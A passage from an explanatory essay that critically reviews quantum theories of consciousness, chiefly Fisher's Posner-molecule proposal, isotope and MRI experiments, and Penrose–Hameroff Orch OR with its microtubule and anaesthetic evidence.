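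The criticism also doesn't apply well to the microtubule estimate. Tegmark treated the nearby ion as stationary, so its force doesn't fluctuate randomly over time. His equation already includes the slower start to decoherence that Dewan attributes to memory.

### Fisher's nuclear spins

In *Quantum Cognition* (2015), the physicist Matthew Fisher accepted that most quantum states in the brain would decohere almost at once and looked for the best candidate for an exception. He chose the spins of atomic nuclei, which interact very weakly with their surroundings.

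A nucleus with a spin of more than ½ also responds to electric fields, which are strong and constantly changing in a cell. Of the elements common in living things, only hydrogen and phosphorus have nuclei with a spin of ½. Fisher chose phosphorus, which cells carry in phosphate ions. In a free phosphate ion, the phosphorus spin stays coherent for only about a second because a hydrogen nucleus attached to the ion disturbs it.

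Fisher therefore proposed that calcium takes the hydrogen's place. Nine calcium ions and six phosphates can form a cluster less than a nanometre across, known as a Posner molecule. Nearly all calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin, so they don't disturb the phosphorus spins. Hydrogen nuclei in the surrounding water would still turn a phosphorus spin about 1,000 times a second if the cluster were still, but it tumbles about 10¹¹ times a second, so their effects nearly cancel. Fisher estimated the coherence time as the tumbling rate divided by the square of the turning rate, 10¹¹/(10³)², or 10⁵ seconds, which is about a day. He and his colleagues later raised the estimate to 21 days.

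The spins also have to become entangled. Cells regularly split pyrophosphate, an ion made of two joined phosphates. Fisher suggests that the ion must first rotate inside an enzyme, clockwise or anticlockwise. The amplitudes for the two rotations add when the two phosphorus spins are in a joint state called the singlet, and cancel for the other joint states, much as amplitudes cancel at detector D1 in the two-path experiment. If so, only ions in the singlet state would react, and the two phosphates would leave the enzyme entangled. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) gives the same account of this step.

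The two phosphates could then end up in Posner molecules in different neurons. Whether two Posner molecules bind to each other would depend on their spins. A bound pair would dissolve easily and release 18 calcium ions. Since calcium triggers the release of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, this could make the next neuron more likely to fire. Two distant neurons could then fire in a correlated way because the Posner molecules inside them are entangled.

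### How long would the spins stay entangled?

Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, pointed out that Fisher had considered how hydrogen in the water disturbs a phosphorus nucleus but had neglected the other phosphorus nuclei in the same cluster. Each nucleus has five such neighbours about half a nanometre away, and their magnetism disturbs it far more than the hydrogen does. Player and Hore calculated that entanglement between two clusters could last at most 37 minutes in pure water at body temperature.

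They expected the real time to be much shorter. Entanglement would be lost faster in the thick fluid of a cell or when a cluster is stuck to a protein, because the cluster would tumble more slowly. Dissolved oxygen is magnetic and would disturb the spins. A cluster could also swap one of its phosphates for one from the surrounding fluid and lose the entangled nucleus.

Even without outside disturbance, the original pair of spins stops being entangled within a second, because the spins in each cluster affect one another. The pair becomes entangled again only occasionally. The entanglement may survive across many spins, but Fisher's mechanism would have to work with that more complicated state.

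Fisher's argument also relies on the cluster being symmetrical. *The Dynamical Ensemble of the Posner Molecule is not Symmetric* (2021) reports that, in simulations of thousands of configurations, the cluster mostly took less symmetrical shapes at room temperature. According to *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025), newer calculations suggest that entanglement between two Posner molecules lasts less than a second.

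Smaller clusters might stay entangled longer. In the simulations in *The Biological Qubit* (2022), clusters with four phosphorus nuclei instead of six kept their spins entangled for hundreds of seconds, which would still be long enough for neural events. But the entanglement has to be produced first, and *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) cites models in which splitting pyrophosphate is an inefficient way to produce lasting entanglement.

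Gassab and colleagues got more encouraging results from a simplified model, in which a tetrahedral arrangement like that of phosphate protects entanglement well. But the model treats the four oxygen atoms as spins that shield the phosphorus, and ordinary oxygen nuclei have no spin. Gassab and colleagues also note that nobody has yet measured coherence in Posner molecules.

A long lifetime alone would not be enough for computation. Kopel (2026), in *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop*, suggests asking how many rounds of processing the entanglement would survive, and points out that Fisher doesn't specify what interaction would do the processing or how fast it would be. A lifetime of 37 minutes would allow about 2,000 steps if each took a second, but none if each took an hour.

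### Do isotopes affect the brain differently?

Fisher's idea can be tested with isotopes, atoms of the same element whose nuclei differ in mass and often in spin. If nuclear spins affect the brain, swapping one isotope for another might change behaviour.

Fisher pointed to a 1986 experiment in which rats received one of two isotopes of lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder. Rats on lithium-6 were more alert mothers than rats on lithium-7. The spin of a dissolved lithium-6 ion stays coherent for up to five minutes, compared with about 10 seconds for lithium-7. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues reported that lithium-6 also suppressed hyperactivity for longer than lithium-7 in rats given ketamine.

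However, lithium-7 is about a sixth heavier than lithium-6, and mass affects chemistry too. Another experiment found that the two isotopes affect the formation of calcium phosphate slightly differently. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* presents this as support for Fisher, but Ma and Wang report that the experimenters attributed it to the isotopes' different zero-point energies. Zero-point energy is the lowest energy a vibrating atom can have, and it depends on the atom's mass.

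Xenon provides a cleaner comparison. It is an anaesthetic gas, and its isotopes differ much less in mass. In 2018 Na Li and colleagues tested four of them on 80 mice and looked for the concentration at which half the animals could no longer turn themselves upright:

| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-129 | ½ | 105% of an atmosphere |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99% |
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70% |
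| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72% |

Mass is unlikely to explain the difference. Xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1% and gave very different results, while xenon-132 and xenon-134 differ by more and gave nearly the same results. But xenon is a weak anaesthetic, so the researchers combined it with another anaesthetic, isoflurane, and calculated the figures for xenon alone. The experiment used about 20 mice per isotope, so the result needs independent replication.

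If the result holds up, it will be good evidence that nuclear spin can affect the brain, but not necessarily that it does so through Posner molecules. Ma and Wang describe an alternative in which the spin affects short-lived pairs of electrons, as in the proposed magnetic compass of birds. These pairs need to stay coherent only briefly, and they don't entangle distant neurons.

An experiment with calcium isotopes gave some evidence against Fisher's hypothesis. Calcium-43 has a nuclear spin of 7/2, so it should disturb the phosphorus spins in a Posner molecule, while ordinary calcium-40 has no spin. In 2020 Chen and colleagues deepened anaesthesia in mice by removing calcium from the fluid in their brains. Injecting either isotope reversed the effect, with no significant difference between them. This counts against the hypothesis only to the extent that the injected calcium got into Posner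 molecules, if there are any.

### The unusual MRI signals

In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported what they took to be signs of entanglement in the brains of living people. An MRI scanner detects the magnetism of hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. Kerskens and López Pérez suppressed the usual signal and found small bursts in time with the heartbeat. The bursts were present when people were awake and faded in some who fell asleep.

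Kerskens and López Pérez borrowed their argument from proposed tests of whether gravity is quantum mechanical. If two quantum systems become entangled only through contact with a third, the third system can't be entirely classical. They took the nuclear spins as the known quantum systems and an unidentified brain process as the third. If the process had entangled the spins, it would have to be non-classical.

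The reasoning depends on the bursts being a sign of entanglement. They resemble a signal called zero-quantum coherence, which involves two or more spins at once. But spins in an ordinary liquid also influence one another through their magnetic fields, and scanners can pick up the resulting multi-spin signals without any entanglement. In a typical 3-tesla scanner, thermal motion leaves only about ten more nuclei per million pointing along the field than against it. Pairs of spins in such a disordered state are not entangled, and the scanner's pulses can't entangle them.

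The heartbeat may be a simpler cause of the signals. Each beat moves blood and makes the brain pulsate slightly, and MRI is very sensitive to motion. According to Ma and Wang, a published comment on the study argued that these effects could produce such signals, and that small changes to the scanner settings can create or remove them. Kerskens and López Pérez replied that their controls were adequate and called for tests at several centres. The difference in the signals between waking and sleep doesn't show which explanation is right, because heart rate and blood flow also change in sleep.

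Ma and Wang, writing in April 2026, found no independent replication. They suggest running the same scan on lifeless test objects, which should show no signal, and on people under deep anaesthesia, whose signal should weaken if it is related to consciousness. Arias-Carrión and colleagues surveyed the wider literature and found no demonstration of entanglement or long-lived coherence in neural tissue that met the standards physicists apply to controlled quantum systems.

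### From a molecule to a firing neuron

Even if phosphorus spins in the brain stay entangled for several minutes, something must amplify their effect until it changes whether a neuron fires. Such amplification is possible in principle. In the retina, one photon changes the shape of one pigment molecule, and a chain of enzymes amplifies that change into a measurable electric current.

In Fisher's proposal the amplifier is calcium. A resting neuron contains about 0.1 micromoles of free calcium per litre, and neurotransmitter release usually requires at least several micromoles per litre close to the release site. By a rough calculation, the 18 calcium ions from a pair of clusters would come to about 7 micromoles per litre if spread through a sphere with a radius of 100 nanometres, which might be enough. Within a millisecond, however, they would spread over about a micrometre, and their concentration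 would fall a thousandfold, to well below the resting level. So a pair of clusters would have to dissolve very close to a release site, or many pairs would have to dissolve together.

Amplification also destroys the superposition. A change in firing leaves traces in millions of ions, and each trace is a record like those of the path detectors. Tegmark argued from this that if different perceptions correspond to different patterns of firing, even a quantum process with a very long decoherence time can't make consciousness itself quantum. Once the process affects neurons, it decoheres along with them. Fisher's mechanism is compatible with this, because the spins stay isolated until two clusters bind, and the binding acts as a measurement. The mechanism would then affect the brain by changing the odds that certain neurons fire. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019)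 concludes that such processes might alter reaction rates in a classical network of neurons but would hardly amount to quantum computing.

Correlated firing would not by itself be evidence of entanglement. In Fisher's simplest example, two pairs of clusters share entangled spins, and binding in one neuron changes the chance of binding in another. But his formula for the joint probability contains only the squared sizes of the amplitudes, with no interference terms. Clusters that carried matching classical labels from the start, like a pair of gloves sent to different addresses, would give exactly the same correlations. To show entanglement, an experiment would have to find correlations between the spins that no such labels could produce.

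## What does the Penrose–Hameroff theory claim, and how has it fared?

The most detailed proposal that consciousness is a quantum process is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, which Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff published in the mid-1990s. They hold that gravity causes quantum states in microtubules to collapse, and that each such collapse is a moment of experience. This reverses Wigner's view, because collapse happens by itself and gives rise to consciousness. Orch OR therefore supports step 4 of the popular argument but contradicts steps 2 and 3.

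Penrose reached the theory through mathematics. He argued that human understanding can't be computation, looked in physics for a process that might not be computation either, and chose collapse. Hameroff then proposed where in the brain collapse might happen.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are lists of axioms with rules of proof that a machine could check. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, he showed how to write a sentence G about whole numbers that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, G would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood. So if F proves only truths, it doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true.

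The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem against the idea that minds are machines in 1961, and Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some algorithm F generates everything that human mathematicians can establish.
2. Mathematicians can see that their own methods are sound, so they can see that F proves only truths.
3. So they can see that F's sentence G is true.
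4. F doesn't prove G, so it doesn't generate everything they can establish.
5. So no algorithm does, and mathematical understanding is not computation.

Most critics attack the second step. Gödel's theorem implies that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement. The mathematician gets further than F only if she knows that F is consistent. She may have good reason to believe this of a short list of familiar axioms. But an algorithm that captured a human brain would be enormously long, and she might not recognise it as a description of her own reasoning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. Gödel's own conclusion was weaker than Penrose's. He held that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve.

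Mathematicians also make mistakes. Gottlob Frege thought the axioms of his system were plainly true until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle. But a computer program can also output statements and later retract those in which it detects errors, and the statements it eventually settles on need not be the theorems of any formal system.

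In 1994 Penrose offered a version in which the mathematician only supposes that she is F and derives a contradiction. David Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from a different assumption, that she knows her own reasoning is sound. Any reasoner certain of that would also reach a contradiction, whether or not she was a computer.

Even if the argument worked, Penrose would need a new physical law, because a computer can simulate the known laws to any accuracy, using random numbers for the results of measurements. He puts the new law in collapse because nobody understands collapse well. Sergi, Messina and colleagues, who support the theory, describe this law as deterministic but non-computable (*The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, 2025). The result of a collapse would not be random, but no algorithm could predict it.

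Non-computability alone would not make the results of collapse useful to a mathematician, since almost every infinite sequence of coin tosses is also non-computable. The results would have to be connected with mathematical truth, and Penrose has no equation that connects them. If the Gödel argument fails, the rest of Orch OR could still be right, but it would lose Penrose's original reason for linking collapse with the mind.

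### Collapse by gravity

Penrose's proposal about collapse draws on general relativity and doesn't involve minds. In general relativity, mass curves space and time. If a lump of matter is in a superposition of two positions, it curves space-time slightly differently in each, so space-time should be in a superposition too. Penrose argues that this causes a problem for the Schrödinger equation, which describes change over a single shared time. There is no exact way to match points in one curved space-time with points in the other, so the energy of the superposition is uncertain.

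He calls the size of this uncertainty E_G. It is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a rigid object, we can picture it as the energy needed to pull two overlapping copies of the object apart against their mutual gravity. Unstable particles whose energy is uncertain by an amount E last for about ħ/E, and Penrose proposes the same rule for superpositions:

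τ ≈ ħ/E_G

For a uniform ball of mass m and radius R in a superposition of two well-separated positions, E_G is about 6Gm²/5R, where G is Newton's gravitational constant. A water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre should then stay in superposition for about 0.08 seconds. The superposition should last less than a millionth of a second for a droplet with ten times that radius, and about two hours for one with a tenth of that radius.

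Interference experiments have not yet tested objects this large. By the same formula, a sodium cluster in the Vienna experiment should stay in a superposition for about 2,000 years, but it crosses the apparatus in well under a second. The droplet whose superposition should last 0.08 seconds is about 15 million times heavier than the cluster.

Another test looks for radiation that collapse might produce. The physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier proposed a similar formula as part of a full equation for collapse. In his model, collapse gives particles small random kicks, which make charged particles give off radiation. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search for this radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, deep under a mountain in Italy. They found less radiation than the simplest version of Diósi's model predicts. The model is consistent with this result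 only if it treats each nucleus's mass as spread over at least about 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly ten times the actual spread of the nuclei in the detector.

Gassab and colleagues point out that Penrose's version predicts no such radiation, so the experiment doesn't refute it. This is partly because his version is less complete, giving a lifetime for the superposition but no equation for what happens to the particles during the collapse.

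The result would matter a great deal to Orch OR if Diósi's model were correct. In the version of Orch OR that Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński defended, the nuclei in a microtubule shift by only about 10⁻¹⁵ metres. If each nucleus's mass is spread over a distance 50,000 times as great, the shift hardly changes how the mass is distributed. By a rough calculation, E_G is then over a trillion times smaller, and the brain doesn't contain enough tubulin to make up the difference.

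### From microtubules to moments of experience

Hameroff became interested in microtubules as a medical student in the early 1970s. In his *Research Overview*, he recalls that the way they separate chromosomes during cell division looked intelligent to him. He began to think of them as molecular computers, and in the 1980s he developed models of how they might process information. When someone asked how this would explain consciousness, he had no answer until he read Penrose's book. Penrose had a theory of collapse but had not identified a part of the brain where it could happen.

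In the first version of Orch OR, each tubulin protein could be in a superposition of two shapes. Many tubulins would become entangled, and their joint state would evolve according to the Schrödinger equation until it reached Penrose's limit and collapsed. The collapse would leave the tubulins in definite states, which would affect how the neuron fired.

Collapse of this kind would also happen in rocks and puddles. Penrose and Hameroff regard those collapses as "proto-conscious" events, without memory or meaning. Sergi and colleagues compare them to musicians tuning their instruments separately. In the brain, signals at synapses, proteins attached to the microtubules and other ordinary processes would adjust the superposition before it collapsed, so that many collapses formed a pattern. The word "orchestrated" in the theory's name refers to this process, which also requires the tubulins to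 be isolated. If their surroundings become entangled with them first, the mass of the surroundings joins the superposition and causes a random collapse.

Penrose and Hameroff originally matched the collapses to brain waves of about 40 cycles per second, or one every 25 milliseconds. Then

E_G = ħ/τ = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/0.025 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules

They equate this with about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, or 2 × 10⁻⁴³ joules each. Such a small shift in the protein's shape is enough because nearly all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus, and moving a nucleus by its own width already gives more than half of its maximum E_G. A tubulin has about the mass of 9,000 carbon atoms, and a rough calculation for 9,000 carbon nuclei gives 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ joules, within a factor of four of their figure.

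E_G grows in proportion to the number of tubulins, so a faster collapse needs more of them:

| Time to collapse | E_G | Tubulins needed | Share of the brain's 10¹⁹ or so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ joules | 10⁹ | 1 in 10 billion |
| 25 milliseconds | 4 × 10⁻³³ joules | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1 in 500 million |
| 10⁻⁷ seconds | 10⁻²⁷ joules | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 2,000 |

The last row shows a change that Penrose and Hameroff made in 2014, after the physicist Anirban Bandyopadhyay and his colleagues reported that microtubules vibrate at millions of cycles per second. The superposition now has to last only a ten-millionth of a second, but it has to include 250,000 times as many tubulins. That is 5 × 10¹⁵, as many as there are in about 50 million neurons. (Ma and Wang give 10¹⁵ for this row, a fifth of what simple proportion implies.) Each tubulin gives the surroundings another chance to record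 its state. By the rough square-root rule that the last section applied to 10⁹ tubulins, a superposition that would last 10⁻⁴ seconds in one tubulin would last about 10⁻¹² seconds in 5 × 10¹⁵ of them, which is still some 70,000 times too short.

The faster rate also creates a problem, because perception takes tenths of a second. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that slower rhythms arise as beats, like the throbbing sound of two piano strings slightly out of tune. Vibrations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles per second would produce a beat of 40 cycles per second. But the beat would be steady only if each vibration held its frequency to within a few parts in a million in a warm cell.

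### How microtubules handle light

Supporters often cite experiments with ultraviolet light as evidence that microtubules have the quantum states the theory requires. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and glows. Energy from an absorbed photon can pass from one amino acid to another.

In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including both Penrose and Hameroff, measured how far this energy travels. They attached a dye to some of the tubulins in purified microtubules. Tryptophan stops glowing sooner when its energy reaches the dye, so the duration of the glow shows how easily energy moves from the tryptophan to the dye. They repeated each measurement three to five times and calculated that energy travels about 6.6 nanometres, a little less than the length of one tubulin. Simulations based on the standard theory,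 in which energy hops at random between neighbours, gave only 1.1 to 1.5 nanometres.

When they added an anaesthetic, the distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane.

Kalra and colleagues offer fairly ordinary explanations for both results. The standard theory treats each amino acid as a tiny antenna, but this approximation fails when two of them are very close together. The electron clouds of close neighbours can also overlap. Either effect would help energy hop further without a long-lasting superposition. In simulations, the anaesthetics bound weakly to many places on the protein, and they probably changed the electric forces between amino acids. Kalra and colleagues also think it unlikely that living things use this energy transfer. Ma and Wang go further than the experimenters by calling coherent quantum motion the more natural interpretation.

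The paper reported no such measurement for a similar drug that isn't an anaesthetic. Hameroff describes another experiment that did include one. Researchers in Florida shone blue light on microtubules, which trapped some of it and released it over more than a second. Both anaesthetics shortened this delay, and an anticonvulsant with a related structure did not. This is a better design, but Hameroff's account gives no sample sizes and says the team was still writing up the results.

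A second line of work concerns superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light together, faster than any would alone. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues calculated that more than 100,000 tryptophans in microtubule structures could do this. They then measured light emission at room temperature and found that intact microtubules re-emitted a larger fraction of the ultraviolet photons they absorbed than separate tubulins did. Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, call this decisive evidence for collective quantum effects in microtubules.

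However, the experiment measured brightness, and the team inferred superradiance from it. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (Echternach, 2026), which is sympathetic to the theory, reports that two 2026 reviews leave open whether ordinary optics could explain the measurements. Even real superradiance would not have to involve entanglement, because classical antennas that oscillate in step also radiate faster together.

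Superradiance is also an unpromising way to store a quantum state, because it makes the energy leave sooner. Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026), in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, simulated the eight tryptophans of one tubulin. Coherence largely disappeared within about a nanosecond in the superradiant state but lasted for tens of nanoseconds in the state that emits light most slowly. Their model includes the loss of energy as light but not the constant motion of the surrounding molecules, which would presumably shorten both times. They also do not assume that neurons compute with ultraviolet light. A photon of the wavelength they used carries about 160 times the typical energy of random motion at body temperature, so heat would almost never excite tryptophan in the brain.

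Bandyopadhyay's group has reported that microtubules vibrate at many frequencies and that these vibrations are linked to firing in cultured neurons. If other laboratories confirm the link, microtubules do more in neurons than most neuroscientists think. But resonance is also common in classical systems, such as wine glasses, and Ma and Wang note that nobody has established that these vibrations meet the conditions of Orch OR in a living brain.

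### Do anaesthetics work through microtubules?

Anaesthetic gases remove consciousness while much of the brain's other activity continues. If consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, the gases might work by disturbing those states.

Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, gives the fullest recent argument that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules. The strength of an anaesthetic gas closely follows how well it dissolves in olive oil. Half a dose of one gas plus half a dose of another works like a full dose of either, even when the two affect a given ion channel very differently. Wiest infers that the gases share one main target. He cites a 2008 analysis that found no ion channel or combination of channels that fit the pattern, but did not rule out microtubules. In a 2017 computer model, the effects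 of eight anaesthetics on vibrations inside tubulin matched their known strengths.

This is a reasonable case for investigating microtubules, but the link with olive oil suggests only that the target has greasy pockets, which many proteins have. Wiest accepts that other targets contribute, since mice with altered receptors for the neurotransmitter GABA are partly resistant to isoflurane. He also notes that anaesthetics stop the movements of plants and single-celled organisms, and takes this as support for microtubules as a target, since all these organisms contain them. But the same finding equally suggests that a drug can act on microtubules without acting on consciousness.

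Wiest's own laboratory tested the idea on rats. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) injected eight male rats with a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilizes them. Before and after the injection, they repeatedly put each rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex, the ability to turn over when placed on its back. The people timing the rats didn't know which drug each had received. The rats took 69 seconds longer on average after the drug (p = 0.0016), with increases in seven of the eight.

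The main weakness is that the sessions with the drug always came second, and rats can become tolerant of isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. Four rats they tested without the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, but over about 70 days of sessions, whereas sessions in the drug experiment continued for up to 22 days after the injection. However, when the four rats began a second series, with sessions nearly as frequent as those after the drug, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the drugged rats. Some of the researchers' other estimates showed no tolerance, or the reverse. A control group that followed the same schedule with dummy injections throughout would have removed most of the doubt.

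If the effect is real, it doesn't have to be quantum. Neurons use microtubules as tracks to carry supplies to their synapses. *Macroscopic quantum effects in the brain* (2025) describes how anaesthetics could damage this transport, reduce the release of the neurotransmitter glutamate and so disrupt brain activity. Khan and colleagues grant that their result may fit classical theories, but consider it a stricter test of Orch OR, which specifically predicted it. They also cite evidence that isoflurane weakens synapses through other proteins. But that evidence concerns how isoflurane works. Even if isoflurane never acts through microtubules, the stabilising drug could have changed the rats' neurons in a way that made them harder to anaesthetise.

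A later study on mice makes the picture less clear. Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, randomly assigned male mice to different drugs or to saline, with 11 or 12 mice in each group. After two to five weeks of treatment, they raised the concentration of isoflurane in small steps and calculated the level at which half the mice would lose the righting reflex:

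| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane level with the drug | Level with saline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Destabilises | 0.74% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | Changes related proteins | 1.16% | 0.97% |

If stable microtubules protect against anaesthesia, both stabilisers should have raised the level. Paclitaxel raised it slightly, but it enters the brain poorly. Epothilone D, which does enter the brain and is closely related to the drug in the rat experiment, lowered it considerably. Ma and Wang write that the mouse study broadly replicated the rat study, and Wiest and Puniani treat it as confirmation. The mouse study supports the general claim that drugs acting on microtubules change an animal's response to isoflurane, but its clearest result, the one for epothilone D, goes against the specific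 prediction that stabilisers delay unconsciousness. Morphine, which acts mainly on opioid receptors, changed the level by about 20%, nearly as much as epothilone D or vinblastine did, so a change in sensitivity is weak evidence about where isoflurane acts.

The evidence from patients is thinner. In a 2015 study, Linganna and colleagues compared women having breast cancer surgery who had already received taxanes, chemotherapy drugs that stabilise microtubules, with women who hadn't. The women who had received taxanes had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first cut and needed more opioid painkillers. Khan and colleagues point out that the two groups didn't differ in heart rate or the amount of anaesthetic they received, and that the patients had different illnesses and treatments. Taxanes also commonly damage nerves and cause pain, which could explain the need for painkillers even if the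 drugs had no effect on consciousness.

### Biological objections and the replies

In 2009 the chemists Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and their colleagues argued that Orch OR was not biologically feasible. At the time, the theory required tubulin to switch quickly between two shapes. Tubulin's known change of shape happens when it splits GTP, a molecule that cells use as fuel, and repeating this at the required rate would take far too much energy. Hameroff had suggested that electrons in ring-shaped parts of the protein controlled the switching. McKemmish and colleagues replied that these electrons are spread around the whole ring in one stable state, so they cannot switch between two positions.

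The same group examined the physicist Herbert Fröhlich's 1968 proposal that a steady supply of energy could make many molecules vibrate in unison. They concluded that the strongly coherent form of this effect could not occur in living tissue.

Supporters have since changed the theory. Gassab and colleagues explain that recent versions rely on superpositions of tubulin's electrical states instead of its shapes. This avoids the objection about fuel, but it makes the gravitational part harder to defend. An electron has about 1/22,000 the mass of a carbon nucleus, and E_G depends on the square of the mass. Electrons alone would contribute almost nothing, so they would still have to displace the nuclei by about the width of a nucleus. The ultraviolet light experiments didn't test whether they do.

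Wiest replies that the work on Fröhlich's idea modelled a straight chain of molecules, while microtubules are tubes. The difference might matter, but someone would have to show by calculation that a tube does better. He also objects that Tegmark's estimate of decoherence assumed thermal equilibrium, which a living thing reaches only in death. A living cell's chemistry is certainly out of equilibrium, but the estimate depends on water and ions colliding with the microtubule, and they still do so at body temperature.

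Wiest and Puniani describe three further requirements of the theory. A neuron's electrical activity has to be able to set the state of its microtubules, because that activity carries information about what we see and hear. The microtubules have to influence the neuron's firing in return, or experience could not affect behaviour. The quantum state also has to extend across many neurons, and they suggest that superradiant light might achieve this by travelling along nerve fibres and entangling microtubules in different cells. Sergi and colleagues acknowledge that entanglement between neurons is unproven. They also report finding no theoretical study of how synapses, membranes or calcium would orchestrate the quantum state, although orchestration is half of the theory.

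### What would count against it?

Hameroff has said he would consider the theory refuted if experimenters failed to find quantum effects in microtubules, or found effects that anaesthetics don't weaken. This is an easy test to pass, because any protein that glows under ultraviolet light shows quantum effects of some kind, and many molecules that bind to a protein change how it glows.

A stricter test would compare many anaesthetics. Ma and Wang suggest that researchers publish their predictions beforehand and measure whether each drug weakens the signal from microtubules in proportion to its strength as an anaesthetic. The test should include similar molecules that don't cause unconsciousness. Khan and colleagues propose looking for the signal in living brains, where it should shift or shrink when the animal loses consciousness. A failure would count against the claim about anaesthetics,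 but a success wouldn't show whether the signal came from the kind of superposition Penrose's formula requires.

Echternach argues that researchers should first measure decoherence times in microtubules directly. Such a measurement would test Orch OR only if the theory's supporters said in advance which superposition they mean, how many tubulins share it and how long it lasts. They have changed the required time from 25 milliseconds to 10⁻⁷ seconds, and Ma and Wang report that even shorter times are now under discussion. The formula τ = ħ/E_G allows shorter times, but they require more tubulin. At about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, the superposition would have to include all the tubulin in the brain.

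The most decisive evidence could come from a physics laboratory. If an object in a superposition showed interference well after the time ħ/E_G, Penrose's account of collapse would be wrong, and so would Orch OR, which depends on it. If the superposition instead collapsed at about that time, with decoherence ruled out as the cause, physicists would have discovered a new law of nature. They would still need separate evidence that the law has anything to do with microtubules or consciousness.

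## Would a quantum brain explain experience?

Suppose that physicists find entangled states in living neurons, that these states last long enough to affect firing, and that anaesthetics remove them. This would be a major discovery about the brain, but it would not by itself explain why those states come with experience when the entangled states in a quantum computer presumably don't.

### Two mysteries and one gap

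In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), David Chalmers suggested that quantum theories of consciousness owe their appeal to a "Law of Minimization of Mystery": consciousness and quantum mechanics are both mysterious, so perhaps they have a common source.

That is a remark about motives, and a theory with a poor motive can still be true. Chalmers's argument against the theories is separate. He sets it out more fully in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, and it runs roughly as follows:

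1. Physics describes the structure of the world and how that structure changes.
2. From facts about structure and change, we can deduce only more facts of the same kind.
3. Facts about what an experience is like are not of that kind.
4. So we can't deduce them from physics.

Quantum mechanics introduces new structures, such as superpositions, and new rules for how they change, but Chalmers holds that the argument applies to it as much as to classical physics. He uses the example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. In his view, she still doesn't know what it is like to see red. Adding the quantum states of neurons to her textbooks would teach her more physics, but not what seeing red is like.

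Chalmers accepts that quantum effects might help to explain what the brain does, such as making random choices or bringing information together. Penrose's non-computable process might explain how mathematicians reach their results, but not why understanding a proof feels like anything. The consciousness-causes-collapse view doesn't explain experience either, because it takes consciousness for granted and uses it to explain physics.

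Some philosophers reject the third premise. They think that once science has explained how people tell colours apart, remember them and talk about them, nothing is left to explain. If they are right, a quantum brain has no special advantage unless ordinary neurons turn out to be unable to do one of those tasks.

### What a bridge principle would have to do

Chalmers thinks a theory of consciousness is still possible. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms, so they added electric charge and electromagnetic forces as basic features of the world. He proposes treating experience the same way, with basic laws that connect it to physical processes. A theory doesn't have to derive such a law, called a bridge principle, from physics, but it does have to state it.

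If researchers found one pattern of collapses in the brain whenever people saw a ripe tomato and another whenever they saw a lime, they would have found a correlation. A bridge principle would be a general rule for getting from a pattern to an experience, including for patterns that nobody has tested. It would imply that the first pattern goes with red and not with green, the taste of salt or no experience at all.

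Ma and Wang apply this demand to three groups of theories. They ask supporters of Orch OR which collapses correspond to the redness of red, and why 40 collapses a second should feel like a continuous stream rather than a flicker. They grant that the second question is less pressing given evidence that perception occurs in brief, separate windows. Fisher's proposal about nuclear spins requires what they call a "double-jump", from spins to firing neurons and then from firing neurons to experience. Every neuroscientist already faces the second jump. Even proof that the unusual MRI signals come from entanglement and vanish in sleep would establish only a correlation with consciousness.

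Most classical theories have the same gap. Chalmers makes a similar complaint about global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its different systems. This gap therefore doesn't make quantum theories worse than their rivals. But quantum theories also rely on doubtful physics, so they need some compensating advantage, and their supporters think the unity of experience provides one.

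### The argument from unity

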